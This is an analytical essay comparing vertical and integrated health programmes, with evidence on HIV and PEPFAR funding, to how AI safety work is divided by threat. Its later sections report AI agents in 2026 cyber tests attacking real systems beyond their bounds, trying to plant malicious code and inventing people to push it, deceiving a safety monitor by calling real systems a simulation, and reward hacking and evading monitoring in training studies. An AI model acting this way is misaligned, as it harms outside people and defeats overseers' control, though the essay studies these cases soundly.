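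Oliveira-Cruz, Kurowski and Mills (2003) reviewed how vertical programmes affected the health systems around them. They found several benefits. Malaria teams had mapped districts and numbered houses so that workers could visit regularly, and the campaign against yaws, a disfiguring skin infection, had introduced quality control in laboratories. The campaign against Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, had set up surveillance in disadvantaged communities. They also found problems with polio programmes, where many volunteers dropped out and targets conflicted with what some communities wanted. The reviewers concluded that "on balance vertical programmes have strengthened health systems rather than undermined them". Their evidence was very limited and consisted mostly of descriptions of single programmes, so their conclusion is better treated as an informed opinion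 than as a measurement.

The trials are hard to combine partly because "integration" can mean so many things. The South African clinics changed only what they offered a patient who was already there, while the Tanzanian truck stops got a different clinic with different hours. *Integration of targeted health interventions into health systems* (Atun, de Jongh and colleagues, 2010) helps to explain such differences by listing six functions that can be integrated, including planning, monitoring and generating demand, where the WHO brief has four elements. The paper is a framework and does not count how many programmes are wholly one type.

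Results also depend on the problem a programme addresses. HIV treatment, unlike vaccination, needs laboratories, outreach workers and years of follow-up, so a result for one may not apply to the other.

### Whether HIV money harmed other care

Researchers have also studied how HIV funding affected the rest of health care. Critics feared that well-funded HIV programmes would hire nurses away from other services and take up laboratory capacity, while supporters expected the new buildings, training and supply lines to benefit everyone.

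Studies of individual clinics mostly support the optimists. Researchers at Brandeis University compared Rwandan health centres that began offering HIV services with similar centres that did not. They found no sign that HIV work had drawn attention away from malaria, measles or malnutrition, and thought it might be improving care overall, according to Medical Xpress' *Study finds HIV/AIDS funding does not undermine health care services* (2012). Rwanda was also introducing community health insurance and performance payments for clinics at the time, which makes the cause harder to identify. *The effects of an HIV project on HIV and non-HIV services* reports that local clinics in Kampala, Uganda, that had an HIV project also increased their tuberculosis, immunization and child malaria services, with no apparent harm to any others. However, well-supported projects in a few clinics may not be typical.

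Grépin (2012), in *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery*, found that between 2003 and 2010 HIV aid crowded out childhood immunization in some countries in sub-Saharan Africa, especially those with the fewest health workers relative to their population. The aid may also have improved some maternal care, such as blood tests in pregnancy. A plausible explanation is that a new programme can build a laboratory within a year or so but can't train a nurse that quickly, so where nurses are scarce it has to take them from other services.

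Case and Paxson (2009) reported the most pessimistic findings in *The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health Services in Africa*, which used 41 household surveys from 14 countries. Care for pregnant women and children deteriorated most in regions with the most HIV. In Malawi, for example, the share of women who reported a blood test during prenatal care fell from 54% in 1995 to 20% in 2005.

But Case and Paxson measured the epidemic, not the money spent on it. The regions began to diverge in the mid-1990s, well before PEPFAR and the Global Fund existed. AIDS killed health workers and impoverished families, and either could have reduced care without donors' involvement. The surveys also measured HIV only once in each region, so Case and Paxson had to estimate earlier levels. Their main analysis assumed a straight-line rise from zero in 1980. FORRT's *The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health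 Services in Africa*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt, from 2020, to reproduce the later published version. That attempt found no significant effect of HIV prevalence.

### PEPFAR and deaths from all causes

Most of the larger studies of PEPFAR use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change in countries that received the programme and subtract the change in countries that did not:

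effect = (recipients after − recipients before) − (others after − others before)

Bendavid and colleagues (2012) compared adult deaths in African countries that were and were not a focus of the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR). Between 2003 and 2008, annual adult deaths fell from 8.3 to 4.1 per 1,000 in nine focus countries and from 8.5 to 6.9 in 18 others. The fall was 2.6 deaths per 1,000 larger in the focus countries, but this difference measures PEPFAR's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. *The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief and adult mortality* (Hein, Bagenda and Luo, 2020) later replicated the study.

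The full analysis, which adjusts for age, income, HIV prevalence and other factors, finds that adults' odds of dying were 16% lower in the focus countries than they would have been without the programme (plausible range 1% to 28%). Hein and colleagues obtained the same result. They also explained that an earlier study by Duber and colleagues had found no effect because it used national averages and stopped in 2006, before much of the benefit had appeared. This is fairly good evidence that PEPFAR saved lives, but it does not show whether PEPFAR helped with anything besides HIV, because the surveys did not record causes of death.

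Gaumer, Crown and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of maternal and child health spillover effects in PEPFAR countries*, compared 90 recipient countries with 67 others from 1990 to 2018 to look for effects beyond HIV. PEPFAR was associated with a rise of 7 to 9 percentage points in the share of children who received the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and with 21 to 27 fewer child deaths per 1,000 births. They found no sign that PEPFAR had crowded out maternal and child health services.

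The vaccination result is plausible, since clinicians whose salaries came from HIV money reportedly spent 30% to 40% of their time on general care. The full reduction in child mortality is harder to believe, because it amounts to about a quarter to a third of child deaths, and HIV caused only about 5% of child deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2003. Other programmes were expanding at the same time. Gaumer and colleagues cite a study of 19 African countries that linked the American malaria programme to lower child mortality and found no significant effect of PEPFAR. Their models that account for each country's starting date also failed some of the checks for parallel trends before PEPFAR began, most often for deaths in childbirth.

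The same problem is clearer in deaths from all causes. Gaumer, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the president's emergency plan for AIDS relief*, estimate that PEPFAR reduced these deaths by 10% to 21% between 2004 and 2018. The reduction was larger where PEPFAR spent more, as one would expect if the programme worked. But the 30 countries that received the least money per person got about $956 million in total for 4.3 billion people, or roughly 22 cents a person over fifteen years. The paper still estimates that PEPFAR cut deaths there by 5.5% to 14%.

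It is hard to see how 22 cents could do that. More likely, recipient countries were improving for other reasons. The comparison countries were also already quite different. Life expectancy there was 71 in 2004, compared with 61 in the recipient countries, and women had an average of 2.6 children rather than 4.0. Their populations were probably ageing faster, which raises deaths per 1,000 people even if nobody's health gets worse. When Gaumer and colleagues controlled for each country's yearly health spending, the effect in the 30 countries was no longer significant. They distrust that model because PEPFAR may have changed how much countries spent.

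Crown, Stenoien and colleagues (2026) give a newer and still larger estimate in *The economic impact of deaths averted in PEPFAR countries*. They attribute to PEPFAR an average reduction of 3.5 deaths per 1,000 people a year in 30 countries that planned their programmes closely with the United States. This amounts to 84.6 million deaths averted from 2004 to 2022, compared with the 26 million usually credited to the programme when only HIV deaths are counted. If both figures were right, PEPFAR would have prevented more than twice as many deaths from other causes as from HIV. Crown and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate PEPFAR's effects from those of other health and development work in the same countries. Some of the difference may be a real spillover from PEPFAR, but a good part of it is probably due to that other work.

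These studies make it unlikely that HIV money did widespread damage to other services, although Grépin's finding about places with few health workers still stands. They provide less evidence about vertical organization than people on either side have hoped, because they all compare places that had more HIV money or more HIV with places that had less. None compared a country that received HIV money with one that received the same amount for general clinics, which is the comparison a donor choosing between the two would need.

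### The case for partial links

The evidence does not favour separate or integrated services in general. It gives somewhat better support to an arrangement in which a programme keeps its own staff and purpose but adds a service that the same people need. The South African HIV tests are the clearest example. The added services can also help the original programme. Balabanova, McKee and colleagues (2010) report in *What can global health institutions do to help strengthen health systems* that when local branches of an African programme against river blindness added other health measures, more people took the river blindness drug than in places that offered it alone. The places were not chosen at random, however, so those that added services may already have been better run.

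The AI equivalent of the South African trial would be a cyber team that keeps its budget and experts but also checks in every evaluation whether the model has noticed it is being tested. The health studies give some reason to try this before merging the cyber and biology teams. They are weaker evidence that the extra check alone would prevent harm, because the trials showed much more clearly that people used the added services than that their health improved as a result.

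## Which AI threats have an owner and which have none

The argument that separate programmes reach neglected problems applies to AI safety only if there are threats that nobody has worked on. A threat has an owner if a team is responsible for understanding it and would be held accountable for failing to do so. In 2026, most of the threats that worry AI researchers had an owner, but some owners had done very little.

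### Lists of threats

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its research agenda in May 2025. It named six risk domains:

- cyber misuse: people using AI to attack computer systems
- dual-use science: the misuse of AI that is very good at scientific tasks, including chemistry and biology
- criminal misuse: AI help with crimes such as fraud
- autonomous systems: AI that escapes control or does harm without meaningful human oversight
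- societal resilience: trouble that emerges as AI spreads, such as unstable markets or overreliance
- human influence: AI that manipulates, deceives or subtly steers people

The agenda also had two areas of "generalised" research. One studied whether evaluations are accurate, and the other tried to get the best possible performance out of a model so that tests don't underrate it. Three more areas (safeguards, control and alignment) looked for solutions. So five of the eleven areas were shared work.

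AISI has since reorganized its teams. One team now tests models' abilities in hacking, autonomy and AI research, according to a 2026 recruitment notice, AISI's *Expression of Interest* for its Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team. AISI's *Expression of Interest* for its Red Team describes three sub-teams, for alignment, misuse and control, none of which is tied to one domain. Combining cyber and autonomy makes some sense, since AISI's job advert *Cyber Security researcher* describes cyber skills as a common bottleneck in scenarios that involve autonomous systems, and in biological and chemical ones too.

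The American counterpart, CAISI, is a research unit at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. As of September 2026, it had one team for chemistry and biology and one for cyber. Its other teams covered the security of AI agents, the measurement of AI in real use, general assessment of frontier models, and partnerships. It had no team for manipulation. It had none for loss of control either, although the agent security team studies reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people score it.

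AI developers keep their own lists of dangers in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that also set out thresholds and what the company will do when a model crosses one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company named five more areas it might track later, for which it was still developing threat models and tests. It also removed persuasion from the framework, planning to handle it through rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

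OpenAI wrote its other list, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to comply with California law and the EU code of practice. Its four categories match the four risks that the EU code requires developers always to assess, including harmful manipulation. European rules therefore seem to have led OpenAI to include in this list roughly what it had removed from the other.

| Threat | AISI research agenda | OpenAI Preparedness Framework | EU code, risks always assessed |
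|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Tracked | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, under dual-use science | Tracked | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not named | Waiting list | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes, under human influence | Handled elsewhere | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, under autonomous systems | Self-improvement tracked, most of the rest on the waiting list | Yes |
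| Fraud and similar crime | Yes | Not listed | Not among the four |
| Images of child sexual abuse | "Emerging area" | Not listed | Not among the four |

OpenAI sets three tiers of danger for each of the other categories but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It has therefore published no level of manipulative ability at which it would hold a model back. OpenAI argues that monitoring a product after release catches influence operations better than testing the model beforehand, and it may well be right.

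These lists keep changing. In a post updated in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added a new type of threshold in certain domains. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The old version was still in use in September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

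### What developers leave off

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve developers' frameworks for the organization SaferAI, scoring each against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a sparse treatment, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% only if nothing could be better. Firm commitments earn more than phrases such as "we may consider". The overall score is a weighted average. The benchmark is deliberately set higher than anything the AI industry has reached, so a score of 20% can't be read like a school exam mark.

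Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median score for identifying risks was 16%. Nine of the twelve developers tracked two to four domains, nearly always chosen from cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. Only Google DeepMind covered all four.

Few developers explained their omissions, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for giving reasons. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria that a risk must meet to be listed, such as being plausible, measurable and severe, but neither explains which criteria the excluded risks fail. Cohere rejected nuclear risks and AI systems that copy themselves because it considered studies of them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This is a poor reason to leave a threat out, since research on a neglected threat will usually be immature.

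The scores deserve some caution because Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and could not tell whether a company does more or less than it promises. They also acknowledge that the scoring involves judgment and that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment. The finding about domains is more reliable than the scores because anyone can check it by counting the domains in each framework.

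### Sorting by stage

Research can also be organized by the stage at which it helps, rather than by harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, in which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses four stages. Researchers first assess the risks of a system, then develop trustworthy and secure systems, and after deployment monitor them and intervene when something goes wrong. The fourth stage, societal resilience, prepares the rest of society for failures that get through, for example by patching vulnerable software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. It became a separate stage only in 2026, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

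This arrangement makes it easy to see when one method helps against several harms. For example, filtering training data is listed under development, and it can keep out both weapons-related material and images of child abuse. But an official who wants to know what researchers propose to do about child abuse would have to search all four stages. The consensus therefore also has an index by policy area, which covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, child safety and mental health. Most developers' frameworks leave out the last two.

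In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) also sort by stage, and they deliberately avoid starting from a fixed set of risks. They suggest an owner for each unsolved problem by naming who is best placed to work on it, such as developers, regulators or outside testers, but nobody is obliged to take it on. They also warn that they may have found few open problems in some areas because researchers understand those areas too poorly to describe the problems.

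### Counting papers

The number of papers on each risk roughly indicates how much attention it gets. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination. One of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and up to three of remedy.

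Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 95.4% of the AI safety and AI ethics papers they studied as not engaging with the other field's concerns. Of the papers that stayed within their own field, 20% dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, 12% with noise and outliers in data, and 10% with learning what people want from a system, which is part of alignment. All three are shared problems. Only the safety papers used the language of catastrophic risk, while concerns such as people having no way to appeal an automated decision appeared only in the ethics papers. Some threats that no safety team owns may therefore have an owner in AI ethics whose work the safety teams never read.

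The count is decent evidence that researchers don't neglect robustness, but it can't show that they neglect any particular threat. It ends in July 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026. The safety half depends partly on which 35 laboratories and researchers the collectors chose, and counting papers doesn't measure money or staff. Many of the categories describe faults in systems, such as jailbreaking or flattery, and a paper on jailbreaking may be equally relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. Some of the work on weapons is secret, and AISI left the details of its dual-use science research out of its published agenda.

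### Three kinds of gap

A threat may have no owner because no domain covers it, or because it falls between two domains. There can also be a shared capacity that every domain needs and none of them funds. These gaps need different remedies, so a funder needs to know which one it is dealing with.

AI-generated images of child sexual abuse nearly had no owner. In May 2025 they were not among AISI's six domains, although the institute was exploring the area, and developers' frameworks do not usually cover them. AISI published an approach to the problem in December 2025. By July 2026 Bengio and colleagues counted sexual abuse material among the forms of misuse that had "grown precipitously".

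The way developers define severe harm helps explain the omission. OpenAI's definition includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. Abuse that harms one child at a time will not reach such a threshold, however many children it harms. Damage to users' mental health also builds up person by person and is missing from most developers' lists. Neither threat is entirely without an owner, since the police have an interest in child abuse and AISI's human influence team studies emotional dependence on chatbots.

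There may be other missing threats that no one has thought of. The best available evidence is whether anyone is looking for them. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers at 0% or 10% on having a process for finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 came closest, by suggesting that their red teams might find some.

The clearest recent case of a threat falling between two lists happened at AISI. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI's agenda had defined cyber misuse as people using AI for attacks, and a cyber evaluation mainly measures whether a model can carry one out. Whether a model will attack someone its operators never named is an alignment question. AISI cautions that it saw only a small number of events and that its own test design partly enabled them.

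In September, AISI's Red Team published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues against separating misuse from misalignment at all, and this case shows how hard it can be to draw the line between them.

AISI had already admitted to a related weakness in *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a job advert with a March 2026 deadline. The institute wrote that risk models, which are detailed accounts of how a harm could come about, were "far less developed" for AI agents than for cyber and for chemical and biological threats. It was hiring a new team to close the gap. The team's sample projects included a model that deceives its developer from the inside and a long cyberattack by agents, so its work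 spans both lists. AISI had a reason to play up the problem it was hiring for, but it works on all of these domains and is well placed to compare them. Autonomous systems had been on its list since at least May 2025, but evidently that had not been enough to produce risk models as developed as those for the other threats.

Secure test environments are an example of shared capacity. Any team that measures dangerous abilities needs one the model cannot escape, but a cyber team gets credit for its findings about hacking and little for making the environment more secure. AISI's engineers did work on the problem. They released tools for isolating agents in August 2025, and in April 2026 they reported that an agent inside one of their isolated environments had worked out which organization was running it and inferred the identity of one of the human operators. But in October, after the incident,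 AISI was still describing security changes it had only recently made and work that remained. AISI had therefore funded secure testing, but too little. Shared testing software has done better, perhaps because every team uses it daily and notices when it breaks.

A new domain team would help with child abuse images but do little for secure testing, because it would need a secure environment too. For threats that fall between lists, it may be enough to make one person responsible for the boundary, or to merge two teams, as AISI did with cyber and autonomy.

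### What only specialists know

Teams organized around shared problems also miss things. A general evaluation team may not know which step in making a weapon is hard, so it may measure how much a model helps with the easy steps instead.

OpenAI notes that an attacker building a nuclear weapon would need fissile material, specialized equipment, and classified expertise. Evaluators without that expertise could see a model pass a long physics exam and still learn almost nothing about whether anyone was closer to a bomb. OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study the threat outside a classified setting. If so, its owner probably has to be a government, whether or not AI developers include nuclear weapons on their own lists of threats.

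Cyber evaluations have a milder version of the problem. AISI built more than 80 automated tests of hacking ability, which run quickly on any new model, but it found that such tests often underestimate what a model can do in skilled hands. It therefore also uses "expert probing", in which cyber and AI specialists work together to see how far they can get with the model. AISI judges that this gives a better picture of what a sophisticated attacker could achieve.

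Specialists also matter when the method is general, such as filtering a model's training data. In October 2026, AISI's chemistry and biology team tested this method as a safeguard for openly released protein models. The filtering was effective and selective, but further training could sometimes undo it. It takes a biologist to judge whether the abilities that remain after filtering are harmless.

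### Whether a list makes gaps visible

Defenders of domain work can reply that a list at least lets outsiders see what is missing, and OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework supports them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the waiting list and argued that OpenAI should not leave the problem to society. The critic could make that complaint because the framework's earlier version had listed persuasion and set a threshold for it.

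A general mandate can make an omission harder to notice, as happened with malaria control inside primary care. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment. That is a sensible way to explain how the safeguards fit together, but readers can't tell from a heading such as "external deployment" whether anyone is working on manipulation.

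The reply is weaker for threats that were never on a list. Outsiders noticed that the persuasion category was missing when they compared two versions of a document, but such a comparison can't reveal a danger that no version has mentioned. A list can also be falsely reassuring. OpenAI's newer framework, for example, has an entry for manipulation but no tiers for it.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking who is working on a listed threat. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The company could have kept the same published categories whether or not it disbanded the team.

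Lists of threats seem to make some omissions easier to spot than a general mandate does. But teams organized around shared problems could get much of this benefit without reorganizing by publishing an index of the harms each project addresses, as the Singapore Consensus does. The index would be more useful if it also named the people working on each harm, because readers would easily notice a harm with no names beside it.

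## Whether AI threats share causes

Atun and colleagues argue that a vertical programme suits a condition with "a single specific cause" but works less well for conditions that have several causes or tend to occur together, such as heart disease, cancer, tuberculosis, HIV and disability. A single bacterium causes tuberculosis, but many people with it have other conditions too.

People who favour shared work in AI safety usually have a different pattern in mind, in which one cause produces many harms. Dirty water is an example from health, because it spreads several diseases and cleaning it helps against all of them. For AI, the argument goes like this, with C standing for whatever the threats have in common:

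1. Several threats arise from C.
2. Developers can change C.
3. Changing C costs less than dealing with each threat separately.
4. So work on C should come first.

The water example also shows how the argument can fail. Walsh and Warren knew that dirty water caused disease and that engineers could clean it, but they put vaccines and rehydration salts first because they expected these to prevent deaths at much lower cost. Briscoe disputed their cost comparison, but neither side denied that the diseases shared a cause.

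In AI, C could be models' general capability, a weakness in their safeguards, or a disposition (a tendency of the model itself that appears in many settings). The argument is stronger for some of these than for others.

### Capability and safeguards

A model that gets better at planning, programming and finishing long tasks becomes more useful to a hacker and probably to a poisoner, even if nobody trained it for either purpose. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described a new Anthropic model as a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. The model did somewhat better than its predecessors on single hacking challenges and much better on simulated attacks with many steps. This is consistent with a general ability to carry out long tasks driving the danger. But the evaluation covered only hacking. To show that capability is a common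 cause, evaluators would need to find that scores in hacking, biology and persuasion rise together from one model to the next.

Even if capability is the most widely shared cause, a safety team can't do much about it, because customers pay for capability. Developers could slow its growth. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that alignment and security had to mature faster than capabilities, and gave this as one reason for supporting a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of AI development. Such an approach would require an agreement among rival companies and probably governments, which a laboratory can't bring about by hiring or reassigning researchers.

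A weakness in safeguards is easier to fix. The universal jailbreak templates that AISI tested are one example, and Anthropic found another in one of its own monitors, which checks records of what models have done, mainly for catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic ran it on the record of a cyber test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

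If a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor about hacking, it could presumably mislead the monitor about other kinds of harm, though Anthropic tested the monitor only on cyber incidents. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor might fix this, but it would have made things worse in another incident, where the monitor would have caught the model only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. Engineers can still work on this specific fault, and fixing it would help with every danger the monitor checks for.

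### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The best-known evidence for a shared disposition is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o (training the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

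In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice gave a list that included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not do this. The effect also appeared when the training gave a model only a score for each answer. Scores alone could hardly teach a model to be a criminal, which suggests that the training strengthened something already there.

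To find out what that was, Wang and colleagues split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each roughly a pattern that the model responds to. They looked for features that had become more active after the bad training, then turned them up and down to see how the model's behaviour changed. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to speech by morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misbehaviour in the models with bad training. The feature was also active on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character, so a model's disposition to misbehave and a weakness in its safeguards may sometimes have the same source.

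Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from the text it is first trained on. A villain would give bad car advice, so training on such advice strengthens the model's tendency to answer as a villain would, even on unrelated subjects such as robbing banks. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. Turning up single features in four openly available models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and turning them down brought misaligned models back to nearly normal. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

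Other results make the cause look less unified. Wang and colleagues also found that models' bad behaviour varied with the kind of bad training they received. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control or to violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors.

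Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalization from the training data. They measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the bad training examples, using the model's internal activity before the bad training. Prompts closer to the examples got worse answers afterwards. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and "evilness" was −0.73, where −1 would mean that answers always improved with distance. That figure slightly overstates the relationship because it uses the best-performing layer of each model, but they found the same pattern in many other layers.

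The researchers also rewrote training data in a different format while keeping its content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer functions, which cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Then they looked for a single "misalignment direction" in the models' internal activity. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it worse, so a developer who tried this because they assumed both models had the same fault would have done harm.

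Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise describe the spread as broad but uneven. They could partly predict it from a model's activity before the bad training. Sometimes misalignment hardly spreads. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six small models on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat, and only one became significantly misaligned, giving bad answers 18% of the time. The ordinary chat seems to have suppressed the effect in the others.

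*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in one medium-sized model and then tested that model on a standard set of harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but its responses to the harmful requests barely changed. If that holds more widely, an emergently misaligned model is not necessarily more willing to help someone build a weapon. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model trained mostly on bad financial advice, but it is a reason not to assume that one bad disposition contributes to every threat on a developer's list.

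Reward hacking may matter more than villainous answers in chat. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on programming problems and found no misalignment on their main test, but they did find more deception and sabotage of oversight. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 real training tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, the model then carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. So the bad behaviour spread to several settings but was still aimed at getting a reward.

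### Reversing it

Developers can change this kind of disposition, at least in the laboratory. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, even though the misalignment had nothing to do with health. The researchers caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

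Training on health advice corrected the model's general misbehaviour, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code than one trained on secure code. Removing that narrower fault took examples of secure code.

A misaligned model that is easy to repair may also be easy to misalign again. Rao and colleagues trained a model alternately on good and bad financial advice. After returning to good behaviour, the model seemed to resist a second round of bad training, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, bad training misaligned the model again.

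In experiments by Wang and colleagues, tests showed no misalignment until bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code, but the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% in both. A single instrument could therefore still give early warning in two unrelated domains, which is a good argument for funding it once rather than separately for each. It worked on faults that researchers had introduced deliberately, and finding an unknown one would be harder.

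### Whether misuse and misalignment need the same work

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) makes a bolder case for shared work, proposing to drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become agents, a person misuses one by telling it to do something on its own. After that instruction, events look much the same as if the system had acted unprompted.

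Ngo pairs up the technical problems on each side:

| To prevent misalignment | To prevent misuse | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor what the AI system does | Monitor what users do with it | Much of the same monitoring infrastructure |
| Detect a system that behaves well until it changes course | Detect a backdoor that someone has planted | Certain inputs radically change the behaviour |
| Stop AI systems from passing each other hidden messages | Stop jailbreaks | An input from outside makes a system do something bad |

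Ngo also thinks that policy should depend more on what kind of group is acting than on whether a person or an AI system is in charge. Openly released models look dangerous if the worry is terrorists with biological weapons, but they might be useful for defence against a state's weapons programme, because the state will have its own models anyway. Ngo therefore suggests thinking in terms of a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders may not know who leads the group, and they usually don't need to know.

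Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that alignment can make misuse easier, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that alignment alone will deal with both misalignment and misuse. It is less of a problem for Ngo's list, which is mostly about monitoring systems and detecting hidden faults. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend robustness, methods of controlling AI systems, and good governance, and Ngo would count some of that work as shared.

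Another objection is that the remedy depends on the first instruction, which is why Shah and colleagues sort risks by who has the bad intent. A company can ban a criminal or require identification, but neither measure would have helped in the cyber tests of 2026, where the users were authorized testers setting a legitimate exercise.

Ngo is probably right that misuse and misalignment call for many of the same tools, but wrong to drop the distinction altogether. Monitoring software can help with both, but somebody still has to decide whether to suspend a customer or retrain a model.

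### The cyber tests of 2026

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge. It ran seven models 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off, to see the most the models could do. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system, and it stopped all the runs within about an hour.

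AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not independent. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

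AISI says the agent misbehaved partly because it was persistent, the task was hard, nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain its behavior. Most of AISI's remedies, such as tighter network controls and live monitoring, would work even if nobody knew why Mythos 5 acted as it did.

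Anthropic had meanwhile been checking its own cyber tests. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed, and it later found a fourth. These incidents were separate from AISI's case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's models got online because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic's models had been told they had no access.

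In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that concentrated on the first three incidents. Anthropic had first described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real systems for part of a simulation. It now concluded that the incidents involved two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

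The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic took the responses the model had received from outside systems and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly recognized such signs in only about 1% of its actions during the incident. Anthropic also replayed a moment just before the model committed to an attack, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from taking its original route.

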